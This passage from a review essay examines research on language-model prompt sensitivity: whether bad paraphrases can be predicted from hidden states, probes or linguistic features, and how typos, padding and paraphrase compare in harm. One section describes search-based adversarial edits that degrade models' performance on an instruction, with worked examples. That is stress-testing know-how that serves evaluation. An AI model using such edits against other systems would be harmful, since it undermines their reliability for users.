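The main positive result also comes from hidden states. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) responds to Cao and colleagues by measuring the distance between the hidden states of different wordings. The worst paraphrase of a request tended to be further from the original than two paraphrases typically are from each other, a statistically significant difference. The further away the worst paraphrase was, the larger the drop in performance.

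The comparison is flawed, though, because it sets the distance from the original to a paraphrase against the distance between two paraphrases. If a single model writes all the paraphrases in a similar style, the original may differ from all of them, and the best paraphrase would then also be unusually far from it. The fairer control is the average distance from the original to all of its paraphrases.

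The correlation between distance and the drop in performance also compares different requests, using only the worst paraphrase of each. Some requests have both wider distances and larger drops, but a tester may still be unable to find the worst of eleven wordings by picking the furthest one. Distance may also partly measure a change of meaning, in which case the signal would flag paraphrases that ask a slightly different question.

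Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, give a mathematical reason to expect distance to matter. They treat the part of the model after a given layer as a smooth function that takes in a hidden state h and returns the log-probability of some next token y. For two versions of a prompt with hidden states h₀ and h₁, a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by its slope at one point, gives

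`log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ ∇log π(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)`

The gradient ∇ records how fast the log-probability changes as the hidden state moves in each direction. The product of two vectors can never exceed the product of their lengths, so, to the same approximation,

`|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇log π(y | h₀)‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖`

If the right-hand side were close to zero, both versions would have to give nearly the same answer. Liu and Chu computed it for eleven small models of up to 4 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions in twelve templates. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between hidden states grew from near 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank with depth, but the bound still rose.

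They contrast this with an image classifier, whose layers mostly draw pictures of the same class together. They argue that language models push prompts with the same meaning apart, so the outputs don't have to agree. The two sets of distances are not on the same scale, because they scaled every vector from the image classifier to length 1, which means no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 is possible only without that scaling. Hidden states also tend to get longer in later layers, so part of the growth in distance may come from length alone.

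In a further experiment, Liu and Chu overwrote the hidden state of one version with that of the other and let the model carry on. In Qwen1.5-4B, the log-probability of the right answer originally differed by 2.49 between versions, a factor of about 12 in probability. Overwriting a quarter of the way through the model cut the difference to 1.66, halfway through to 1.06, and three-quarters of the way through to 0.73, a factor of about 2. They take this as proof that distance causes the sensitivity, but the later layers work only from hidden states, so making those states match was bound to bring the outputs closer.

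The bound is hard to use for prediction because it limits the size of a change but doesn't show whether the change is for better or worse. Two wordings can be far apart because one is much worse or much better than the other, and if the shift is at right angles to the gradient, the answer hardly changes. The bound also followed a similar trend when Liu and Chu used the letter of a wrong option instead of the right one, so a tester could compute it without knowing the answer, but would learn only how much the output could change.

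Within a family, models with a higher average bound did tend to have a higher PromptSensiScore, an existing measure of how often a model's answer changes between right and wrong across templates. However, each family has only two or three models, and the comparison is between models rather than wordings.

The twelve templates are also only loosely equivalent. Some end with "Answer:" and others stop after the last option. A person would read both as the same question, but the most natural next token is a letter after "Answer:" and could be almost anything after the last option. This may be why, for most of the models, the choice of template explained more of the variation in raw next-token scores than the choice of question did.

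Liu and Chu also compared kinds of edit by how far each one moves the hidden state. Typing errors usually moved it furthest, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, then replacement words. The main text and the appendix contradict each other on whether reordering a template moves it further than swapping in a synonym. These distances show where larger changes are possible, not which edits lower the score.

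### The model's own opinion

The simplest approach is to ask the model. Cao and colleagues showed a model two wordings of a request and asked which would lead it to give the more helpful, accurate and comprehensive response. They did this for every pair of wordings, and separately for the best and worst wording of each request. The table shows how often the model chose the wording that had scored higher with that model.

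| Pairs shown | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Llama-2 70B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 50.05% | 49.84% | 53.02% | 50.16% |
| Best against worst | 49.73% | 50.57% | 58.92% | 51.00% |

Noisy labels are a poor explanation for these results. Even if label reliability were only 0.10, a model that could always tell which wording was better would pick it in 77% of the best–worst pairs, yet three of the four models are within one percentage point of chance. Llama-2-70B may have a slight ability to tell which wording is better, since with about 100 requests chance would rarely move the all-pairs figure more than 2.3 points from 50%. But it still preferred its own worst wording to its best about 41% of the time.

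The researchers presented each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the option listed first. But a model that always chose the first option would then score exactly 50%, however well it could judge the wordings. The three scores near 50% could come from that habit, an inability to judge the wordings, or both. Comparing the probabilities that a model gives to the two options, averaged over both orders, would distinguish these explanations.

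These models are old, and newer ones might judge prompts better. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, give a reason to doubt this, although they did not test wordings. They had models predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations, such as whether they would give in to pushback or misuse a tool, and compared the predictions with what the models did. A model's answers about capable AI agents in general predicted its behaviour just as well as its answers about itself, and other models' answers about themselves predicted it at least as well.

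Larger frontier models showed no detectable gain in specific self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar attribute any improvement to a better general theory of how AI assistants behave. If the same holds for wordings, a current model could probably spot a prompt that would confuse most models. That might help on the 21 or so requests in RobustAlpacaEval where all seven models' rankings agreed well above chance. The model would be much less likely to spot a wording that is bad only for itself.

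## Why do some studies find that prompt success can be predicted?

Cao and colleagues failed to identify a request's worst wording from a model's internal signals, but other researchers report that they can predict whether a prompt will succeed, sometimes with high scores. Most of this conflict is explained by which prompts each study compared. In pooled prediction, the prompts ask for different things, so a predictor can do well by recognising hard requests. That doesn't help in within-request prediction, where the prompts are all wordings of one request and share its difficulty.

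Suppose a test has 100 requests with ten wordings each. The model succeeds with nine of the ten wordings for each of 50 easy requests, and with one of the ten for each of 50 hard ones. A predictor that forecasts success for every wording of an easy request and failure for every wording of a hard one is right on 900 of the 1,000 prompts. But it gives all ten wordings of a request the same score, so it can't help a user choose the better of two wordings.

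Many of these studies report a measure called AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect predictor gets 1. The predictor in the example gets 0.90. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the measure into two parts:

`AUROC(pooled) = λ · AUROC(within) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(between)`

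Here λ is the share of success–failure pairs in which both prompts belong to the same request. In the example, only 900 of the 250,000 pairs are of this kind, so λ is 0.0036 and performance within requests hardly affects the pooled AUROC. If a study tries each request only once, λ is zero and the AUROC contains no within-request information.

A predictor can do well using only the difficulty of a problem. Bulut predicted whether each of 192,315 answers by DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 mathematics problems was right, based on the model's other attempts at the same problem. For 92% of the problems there was only one other attempt. Without using the text of the problem or the answer, the predictor reached an AUROC of 0.873. Published probes that read hidden states to predict success on reasoning problems score between 0.79 and 0.95.

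### Which questions will the model get right?

In *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025) try to predict the effect of wording directly. Their dataset, PromptSET, has 11,469 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. Two small open models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Mistral-nemo, wrote nine variations of each question and also answered the prompts. The task is to predict whether the model will answer each prompt correctly.

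The researchers trained their predictors on 8,028 of the questions and tested them on the other 3,441, so no test question had a variation in the training data. They tried three approaches: asking a language model whether it could answer the prompt, training BERT (a small language model from 2018) as a text classifier, and using methods that search engines use to predict whether a query will return good results. One of those search methods, BERT-PE, also needs training. The ranges in the table cover the two models that answered the questions.

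| Method | Accuracy, TriviaQA | Accuracy, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA's self-assessment | 47–49% | 17% |
| Mistral's self-assessment | 50–52% | 37% |
| Measures of how specific the words are | 48–51% | 53–57% |
| BERT classifier | 66% | 53% |
| BERT-PE | 65–66% | 71% |
| Always predicting failure | 52–55% | 89% |

The last row is not in the paper, but it follows from the published accuracy, precision and recall. Those figures imply that the models answered 45% to 48% of the TriviaQA prompts correctly and only about 11% of the HotpotQA prompts. BERT therefore beats the best constant guess by 11 to 14 points on TriviaQA, but every method does worse than the best constant guess on HotpotQA.

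Accuracy is a poor measure of prediction on HotpotQA because the language model answers only about 11% of the prompts correctly. A rule that always predicts failure would be 89% accurate, while BERT-PE is 71% accurate. BERT-PE did learn something, though, since the language model correctly answered 22% of the prompts that BERT-PE marked as answerable, twice the overall rate. The published figures for BERT on HotpotQA are inconsistent. A precision of 0.813 and a recall of 0.017 would give an F1 score (their harmonic mean) of 0.03, but the paper lists 0.36 and 0.377 for two very similar rows.

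Self-assessment failed mainly because it nearly always predicted success. LLaMA's precision and recall imply that it classified about 97% of the TriviaQA prompts and 93% of the HotpotQA prompts as ones it could answer.

PromptSET pools its scores across questions. When a model answered the original question correctly, it usually answered many of the variations correctly too, and when it missed the original, it usually missed most of them. A classifier can exploit this by learning which topics and kinds of question the model handles badly. Splitting the data by question stops the classifier from memorising particular questions, but not from learning what hard questions look like. We therefore can't tell from the 66% whether BERT would pick the better of two variations of the same question more than half the time.

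Razavi and colleagues found that variations closer to the original prompt were more likely to get a correct answer, so similarity seems to help predict which wordings of a request will succeed. Part of this effect may arise because some rewordings change the meaning. In one of their examples, "At which city do the Blue and White Niles meet?" becomes a question about the "geographical location" where they meet, which no longer tells the model to name a city. The model replied "Sudan's confluence" and got no credit, because the expected answer was Khartoum.

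*Knowing How to Edit* (2025) comes nearer to the right comparison because it trains an evaluator to score several candidate prompts for the same query without running them. The candidates are fixed templates, prompts that a language model wrote for the query, and hybrids that combine parts of two other prompts, so they can differ in the advice they contain as well as in their wording.

### Sentence structure as a predictor

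The most detailed attempt to predict scores from a prompt's language alone is *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features* (Motger, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026), which covers a single prompt. Five open models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters sorted 625 software requirements into functional ones (what a system must do) and non-functional ones (how fast, secure or easy to use it must be). The prompt defined both classes, and only the definitions varied.

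The researchers started with 100 pairs of definitions. For each pair, the model Qwen3-32B wrote 90 paraphrases, each meant to lower, keep or raise one of 30 linguistic measures, such as sentence length. A program then measured 124 features of the words and grammar in each of the 9,000 paraphrases, and they trained statistical models to predict the classification scores from those features.

The best of these models, a random forest, reached an R² of 0.38 to 0.42, depending on the score it predicted. R² is the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explain, and always guessing the average gives about zero. For F1, the predictions were off by 4.5 points on average, compared with about 6.5 points using the feature sets that carried no information. Noun compounds, long words and chains of items joined by "and" were associated with lower scores, while vocabulary variety made no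 difference.

These labels should be much more reliable than the ones in RobustAlpacaEval, because each score rests on 625 classifications. The weak point is how the researchers split the data. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on nine tenths of the data and tests on the remaining tenth. They balanced the folds by linguistic measure and target, but don't mention keeping variants of the same starting pair together. Each variant shares its starting pair with 89 others, so on average about 80 of those would have been in the training data when the researchers tested it.

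A random forest could learn to recognise a prompt's starting pair from its grammar and predict the usual score for that pair's variants. If one pair lists twenty quality attributes and another gives a single plain sentence, their paraphrases will mostly keep that difference. The best linear model reached an R² of only about 0.16, which is what would be expected if the forest were memorising pairs in this way. Motger and colleagues interpret the gap between the linear model and the forest as evidence that the features interact, which could also be true. Repeating the analysis with all 90 variants of a pair in the same fold would settle the question, and they have published the data.

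In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) describes making the same mistake in earlier work. Kirin had built several rows of data from each source item and split the rows at random, so rows from the same item ended up in both the training and test sets, which inflated the results.

The study shows that success can be predicted when prompts from different families of definitions are pooled. It may also show that some paraphrases of one definition are predictably worse than others, but its scores do not separate these two kinds of prediction. The 625 requirements are the same for every variant, so the families differ in the content of their definitions, not in the difficulty of their inputs.

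The five models gave similar rankings of which features matter, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.95, which is the finding most relevant to whether models share bad wordings. These correlations aren't comparable to the agreement of about 0.11 between models' rankings of wordings in RobustAlpacaEval, because a feature can be important for two models while affecting their scores differently. If the forest mainly uses grammar to recognise families, the features that identify a family would matter for every model, even if the models disagreed about which families were bad. Correlating the five models' scores across the 9,000 variants would directly test whether they share bad wordings.

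The length of the definitions was the most important feature for Llama 3 but ranked between 12th and 51st for the other models. Motger and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Leidinger and colleagues, which compared prompts with the same meaning and found that length, perplexity and word frequency did not reliably explain which prompts performed better.

### Probes that forecast a correct answer

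The highest prediction scores come from probes on hidden states. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competition problems. A probe used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, to predict whether the first attempt would pass the tests, with an AUROC of 0.881.

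Harder tasks tend to have longer descriptions, and prompt length alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.657. To control for length, the study estimated how each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state changes with it and subtracted that part. The probe still reached 0.842. This rules out a simple effect of length, but length is only one sign of difficulty. The study did not test how well the tasks' easy, medium and hard tiers alone would predict success. It also made only one attempt at one wording of each task, so its result is purely pooled across tasks.

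Hidden states carry information about how difficult a problem is. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports that a linear probe can recover human difficulty ratings for competition mathematics with a rank correlation of up to 0.88. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) estimated each model's own success rate on each problem, using 50 runs for small Qwen models and five for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Their probes predicted the Qwen maths models' success rates with a rank correlation of 0.64, against 0.47 for a predictor that used only the words of the question. They conclude that the hidden states encode a kind of difficulty specific to the model. This is useful for deciding which model should take a question, but not for choosing between two wordings of it.

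Their forecasts also got worse as the model reasoned for longer. When gpt-oss-20b moved from low to high reasoning effort, its accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The results of a long chain of reasoning are harder to predict from the prompt, and most leading models now reason before they answer.

Some studies found that a probe had little advantage over simpler predictors. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe for correct answers was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best predictor based on the prompt's visible features, but 2.5 points less accurate among obscure questions, where difficulty varies less. The same hidden states were more useful for predicting whether the model would refuse or make something up, beating a predictor based on word counts by 7.4 points. The paper explains that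 the model's own computation determines whether it refuses, whereas the correctness of an answer also depends on facts about the world. If so, a wording that provokes a refusal may be easier to spot in advance than one that leads to a wrong answer, but the study compared different questions, not different wordings of the same question.

Other probes read the hidden states after the model has begun to reason. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) predicted whether each intermediate answer in a chain of reasoning was correct, to some extent even before the model had finished stating that answer. They report no baseline that uses only the question, and Bulut predicts that their result would shrink considerably with one.

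Bulut tested that idea on a similar probe, using 256 answers by a 7-billion-parameter model to each of 128 mathematics problems. The probe read the model's hidden states after the first four tokens of the answer. Its AUROC pooled across problems was 0.849, close to the 0.84 in the study Bulut was reconstructing. When Bulut compared right and wrong answers to the same problem, on the 22 problems with enough of both, the probe scored 0.496, which is about chance. The pooled AUROC also fell to about 0.55 once the model had written 32 tokens. Bulut attributes these results to the probe reading the problem's difficulty from a trace that the prompt leaves in the hidden states and that fades as the model writes.

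Kirin found a small signal that remains in the within-question test. The study tested Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that passes each token through the same layers four times, on synthetic logic puzzles. A probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning, limited to cases where the model had not yet stated an answer, reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model gave its own tokens. On 1,164 harder puzzles, facts about the question, such as the depth of the proof, did about as well as the probe when combined with those probabilities (0.681 against 0.683).

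Kirin then took pairs of answers to the same question, one right and one wrong. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for the question facts and token probabilities. A simple program that counted words in the same 48 tokens reached 75%, so the visible text also contained the signal. The signal came mostly from pairs in which the wrong answer appeared sooner. On school mathematics problems, the probe scored the right answer higher in 53% of 253 pairs, which is consistent with chance.

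Both of these within-question tests compare answers to identical prompts, so the differences they try to predict are random variation between repeated runs. The probes also use text that the model has already begun to write. A person choosing between two wordings needs to know whether one prompt has a higher success rate than the other before the model writes any answer. Bulut's and Kirin's methods would apply to that question, but the numbers they report are not evidence about it.

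### Wordings that tilt the answer

One kind of bad wording pushes a model towards the same answer every time, and a tester can detect this from the model's scores. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 1,200 logical conclusions to check, half of them valid. It answered YES every time and so scored exactly 50%. But the gap between its scores for YES and NO was usually larger for the valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.89. The scores were shifted so far towards YES that these differences never changed the answer.

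They repeated the test over 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer labels and order of options. Accuracy fell as the shift grew (rank correlation −0.93), while the model's ability to rank valid above invalid conclusions changed much less. A developer could therefore run each candidate phrasing over a batch of inputs and distrust any whose answers lean heavily toward yes or no. The developer would need to know only roughly how many answers should be yes, not which ones.

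The method predicts how well different phrasings of one instruction will work, although the 90 combinations also mix five models. The correlation is strong partly because of how the method works. Once a model ranks the conclusions well, the position of the threshold largely determines how many it gets right. The method also needs many inputs and a short list of possible answers, so it is of little use to someone with one open-ended request.

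### High averages and steady scores

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, claim a general law that links a prompt's average score to its stability. They took 12,000 instructions and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten variants of each. Qwen-plus answered all 132,000 prompts once, and Grok 4 Fast scored the answers from 1 to 100. For each instruction they then calculated the mean and the standard deviation of its eleven scores, and fitted a line:

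`mean = 93.60 − 1.083 × standard deviation`

The line accounts for 70% of the variation in the means. Xie and colleagues conclude that prompts with higher average performance are systematically more robust.

Much of the relationship between the mean and the standard deviation would appear whatever caused the bad answers. Both are calculated from the same eleven scores, on a scale that stops at 100. If ten answers score 90 and one scores 10, that single failure lowers the mean from 90 to about 83 and raises the standard deviation from 0 to 23. An instruction can only have a mean near the top of the scale if nearly all its scores are high, so those scores cannot vary much. With one answer per wording, random failures have the same effect as failures caused by the wording.

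The judge may have added to the spread, because it scored all eleven answers to an instruction together and was told to use the full scale and to give different scores even for subtle differences. Four of the ten variants were also not strictly equivalent to the original, since two added irrelevant background and two made the request vaguer. Two more contained deliberate typing errors.

The study does not forecast anything, because the average is only available after the model has answered every wording. The closest it comes is a list of expressions that are more common in instructions with high and steady scores, such as "algorithm", "protocol" and "step-by-step explanation". This comparison also pools evidence, in this case across 12,000 different tasks. A word like "algorithm" may mark a programming task that Qwen-plus handles well, and adding it to a request about something else might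 not help.

### An experiment that would settle it

PromptSET has thousands of questions, but it scores predictions across all prompts together and runs each prompt only once. Cao and colleagues compared pairs of wordings of the same request, which is the right comparison, but they had only about 75 requests for training and one score per wording. A decisive test would need thousands of questions, comparisons between wordings of the same question, and repeated runs of each prompt.

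The tester would start with paraphrases checked to have the same meaning, so that a predictor couldn't succeed by spotting wordings that changed the question. The model would answer each wording at least 20 times, and its average result would be the label for that wording. All wordings of a request would go into the same fold, so that the predictor would be tested only on requests it hadn't seen. The predictor's score would be the share of pairs of wordings within a request that it puts in the right order.

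That score should be compared with a ceiling. For an imperfect predictor, the formula for the ceiling on Cao and colleagues' probe becomes √reliability times the true correlation, which is the correlation between the predictor's scores and the wordings' real success rates within a request. The table uses the earlier example, in which the wordings' success rates average 80% with a standard deviation of 10 points.

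| Runs per wording | Label reliability | Perfect predictor | Predictor with a true correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 67% | 55% |
| 20 | 0.57 | 77% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.87 | 88% | 59% |

For a weak predictor, increasing the number of runs from 20 to 100 adds only two points, so extra computing is better used on more requests. With eleven wordings each, increasing the number of requests from 100 to 600 would reduce chance variation from about 2.3 points either way to under one, making the 57% in the table clearly distinguishable from chance. A result near 50%, with a ceiling of 77%, would then be good evidence that the predictor has no predictive power.

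Two further checks would guard against false success. A predictor that uses only the original question should score exactly 50%, and any other result would mean that information had leaked between wordings. Any probe should also be compared with a simple text-only predictor, such as a word-counting program, since Kirin's text-only predictor did as well as one using hidden states. To keep difficulty from dominating the training, the tester could average the hidden states of a request's wordings and subtract that average from each wording's hidden state, as Bulut did for answers to the same problem.

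Groups that have already published on the subject could run a study of this size. Xie and colleagues generated 132,000 answers, the number needed for 600 requests with eleven wordings each and 20 runs per wording.

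## Do ordinary rewordings do as much harm as damaged prompts?

Studies of prompt sensitivity mix fluent paraphrases, accidental damage such as typos and stray quotation marks, and edits that a search program kept because they made the model fail. "Worst case" means something different for each kind of change.

A careful user might choose even the worst fluent paraphrase of a prompt. Cao and colleagues tested only fluent paraphrases and deliberately excluded flawed prompts because they expected those to lower performance.

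Accidental damage has no natural worst case, since a tester can keep adding typos until nobody could read the prompt. A score for damaged prompts is meaningful only if the rate of damage is reported with it.

When a program searches for the prompt edits that most reduce performance, the worst case it finds depends on which changes it may make and how many it may try. The search gets closer to the true minimum performance than a random sample of wordings does, but it does not show how often users would type the prompt it finds.

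### Edits found by search

The best-known search study was first called PromptBench. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, adapted seven methods of attacking text and aimed them at the instruction, leaving the test items alone. For an instruction P, items x and correct answers y, the search looks for the change δ, within a set of permitted changes C, that does the most harm over the whole data set:

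`max over δ in C of Σ loss( f([P + δ, x]), y )`

The result is therefore an estimate of worst-prompt performance at the task level. Finding one such instruction took about 100 passes through the data on average. The study produced 4,788 edited prompts across 13 data sets.

The table shows how each method changed one instruction, "As a mathematics instructor, calculate the answer to the following problem". The last column gives the average relative fall in score over all data sets and six models. For example, a drop from 80% to 60% is a relative fall of 25%.

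| Method | Change to the example | Average fall |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | "instructorr", "answers" | 21% |
| DeepWordBug | "iestructor", "answex" | 17% |
| TextFooler | "prof", "address" for "answer" | 31% |
| BertAttack | "sum" for "answer" | 33% |
| CheckList | adds "KjPJJ2a7RB" | 12% |
| StressTest | adds "and false is not true" | 11% |
| Translation into English from another language | "Compute the result of" | 22% |

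Swapping words did the most damage. The study's introduction reports an average fall of 39% from word swaps, but its results section reports 33%, which matches the table.

The averages combine models with very different losses. Google's UL2 lost 8% and ChatGPT 18%, while Vicuna, an early open chatbot, lost 69%. Vicuna's loss is hard to interpret because the model scored only 21% on a two-way sentiment test with undamaged prompts, well below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4 also lost 8%, but Zhu and colleagues could not afford to search for prompts that would lower its scores, so they reused the ones that had lowered ChatGPT's.

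Prompts found by attacking one model usually do less harm when reused on another. BertAttack prompts found on ChatGPT lowered performance by 8% on UL2 and 5% on Google's smaller T5-large, compared with 16% and 21% for prompts found on those models directly. GPT-4's apparent steadiness may therefore partly reflect the use of reused prompts, which are a weaker test.

Some of the worst failures probably occur because the altered prompt loses the instructions about answer format. In a further test, GPT-4 classified sentiment in sentences that were themselves adversarial. It scored 63.5% with the original instructions and 0% with the BertAttack and translated versions. A model that misunderstood the sentences but still chose between the two labels would be right about half the time, so GPT-4 seems to have stopped replying with those labels.

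### Typos, padding and paraphrases side by side

Romanou and colleagues applied both damage and paraphrase to the same questions, which allows a direct comparison. Their *Brittlebench* uses eight benchmarks, six of them multiple-choice. It has fifteen kinds of edit in four groups:

- Word-level damage includes typos, dropped function words, split or merged words and stray spaces.
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
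- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrase rewrites the question with new vocabulary, new syntax or no fixed rule.

The table gives accuracy on the original multiple-choice questions and the points lost under the worst edit in each group, for six of the eight models.

| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level damage | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
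|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 73.97 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.53 | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.50 | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.41 | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 43.48 | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by less than one point, if at all, for every model in the table except GPT-5. All three paraphrases raised Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy by 1.8 to 3.2 points. Word-level damage lowered every model's accuracy by at least 6 points, and putting quotation marks around the prompt was the most harmful edit for several open models.

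The prompts were heavily damaged, though. At the default setting, each word had a 50% chance of getting typos, and so did each character in a chosen word. The edit that hurt Opus 4.5 most inserted up to ten spaces after one character in ten. Few people type like that, and Opus still lost only 4.28 points to the typos. In a separate test on two open models, accuracy fell almost steadily as the number of typos rose.

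GPT-5 lost 5.66 points to paraphrase, an apparent exception, but it also lost 3.68 points from extra space around punctuation alone, which lowered Opus's score by 0.19. All twelve edits other than padding lowered GPT-5's score by at least 3.5 points. Either almost any change to the prompt lowers its score, or its one run on the original questions scored a few points too high, by luck or because of some difference in set-up. Romanou and colleagues ran each condition once, so their data can't show which explanation is right. They also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its results may not hold at higher settings.

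The confidence intervals are wide too. Resampling the six benchmarks gives 0.7 to 12.4 points for GPT-5's paraphrase loss and 0 to 1.5 points for Opus's.

Even modest losses can change how models rank. A single kind of edit changed the order of the six open models in 63% of cases.

### How much of the variation comes from the prompt?

Romanou and colleagues turn their split of the variance into a brittleness score, which is the prompt's share of the total:

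`brittleness = variance within questions / (variance between questions + variance within questions)`

The score was about one half for most of the open models and over one quarter for the two commercial ones. Changes to the prompt accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, two tests of academic knowledge. Difficulty accounted for most of the variance on the other four multiple-choice benchmarks.

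A score of one quarter implies many changed answers. Suppose a model gets 80% of answers right. The total variance is then 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and a quarter of this, 0.04, lies within questions. The variance within any one question is at most 0.25, when half the versions get a right answer, so at least 0.04 ÷ 0.25, or 16%, of the questions must have a mixture of right and wrong answers. The average loss could still be a few points.

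The score covers all fifteen edits together, so it does not show how much of the instability comes from paraphrases. It also includes any variation between repeated runs of the same prompt, and a harsher set of edits would raise it.

### Combined damage, code and reasoning

Two edits together can do much more harm than one. On MMLU, some pairs of edits lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by up to about 45%, and the order of the edits mattered. This test covered only one small model and one benchmark, so it does not show how much such edits would harm a frontier model.

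The most extreme losses came on HumanEval, which asks a model to complete a short Python function. Word-level damage to the prompts cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3-70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied the broken spacing into their programs, as in `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`, so the code would not run even though its logic was often intact. Because a stray space that is harmless in an English sentence can break a program, these edits arguably changed the task.

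On GSM8K, a test of school math word problems, padding cut Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65.1% to 20.5%. The starting figure is suspiciously low, because a Qwen3 model of the same size scored 94.2% on the original wording in the study by Faghih and colleagues. The prompt format or the scoring program may have been losing correct answers even without padding, and padding could have increased that loss.

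Chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its steps before answering, only slightly reduced the harm from damaged prompts. Romanou and colleagues tested Opus 4.5 with and without it on three kinds of word-level damage. Accuracy fell by 2.79 points without chain-of-thought, from 92.00% to 89.21%, and by 2.38 points with it, from 93.02% to 90.64%. A GPT-5 judge also rated the written steps about two points lower out of 100 when the prompt was damaged.

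These drops are smaller than those in the main table partly because they are averages over the three edits, not the worst of the three. The comparison also left out questions for which a program could not extract an answer.

### Slips of the keyboard

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, used lighter damage. They put one typo in each of a chosen share of words, replacing a character with a neighbouring key ("expkains") or swapping two adjacent letters ("meltde"). In a third kind of edit, they inserted fillers such as "um" and "you know".

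With one word in ten affected, swapped letters cut the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K from 84.5% to 56.9%, and wrong-key edits cut it to 70.6%. Fillers left it at 84.0%. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-5.4 before and after the wrong-key edits, with reasoning switched off and with reasoning set to high.

| Test | Reasoning off | Reasoning high |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a passage) | 88% → 77% | 89% → 70% |
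| PIQA (everyday physical sense) | 95% → 79% | 91% → 83% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 83% → 77% | 86% → 63% |
| GSM8K | 97% → 93% | 96% → 87% |
| Average | 90.8% → 81.5% | 90.5% → 75.8% |

Swapped letters lowered scores by 5.0 points with reasoning off and 8.7 with it on. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the damage, but the evidence is thin because each cell rests on 100 questions. For wrong keys, the average losses in the two settings differ by 5.4 points, and that difference would have a standard error of about 3.5 points if the samples were independent. The standard error is probably somewhat smaller, since both settings answered the same questions. On PIQA, however, the damage was worse with reasoning off. The results do show that reasoning did not remove the problem.

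Typos reduce accuracy partly because of the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. It usually keeps a common word as one token but splits a misspelled word into rare fragments. The model is less familiar with these fragments, and it also gives them more attention, the weighting that controls how much each token draws on the others. In four open models, researchers replaced the damaged tokens' vectors, the attention pattern, or both with those from the clean prompt. Restoring both recovered 45% to 71% of the lost accuracy in three models. Restoring only the attention pattern made three of the four models worse, because they then applied the correct pattern to vectors that were still damaged.

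Where a typo falls matters more than how much attention it draws. Among GSM8K problems that a model had solved undamaged, 77% of answers became wrong when a swap affected a number and 33% when it did not. In another test, damaging the relevant part of a problem lowered scores by 21.0 points, while the same damage to an irrelevant sentence lowered them by 2.5.

These edits can change numbers, which weakens the claim that they preserve meaning. If a swap turns "48 apples" into "84 apples", the problem is still clear but has a different answer. The scoring program then marks a model wrong for correctly solving the problem as written. *Brittlebench* avoided some of these errors by protecting equations and mathematical expressions from typos.

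### Why paraphrases look mild in one study and harmful in another

In *Brittlebench*, the worst paraphrase lowered Opus 4.5's score by less than half a point, whereas Cao and colleagues found a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B. Newer models may well be less sensitive to rewording, but the two figures also measure different things.

Most of the difference probably comes from when the scores were averaged. Romanou and colleagues averaged accuracy over all the questions and all six benchmarks, then picked the worst of three kinds of paraphrase. Cao and colleagues picked the worst of eleven wordings for each request, then averaged. If each paraphrase corrects as many answers as it makes wrong, the first method shows no loss, however many individual answers change.

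The number of wordings matters too. With only three wordings per request, the gap for Llama-2-70B would have been about 24 points.

The tasks also differ. Multiple-choice questions leave less room for change than open-ended requests, where the win rate can fall without the reply becoming wrong.

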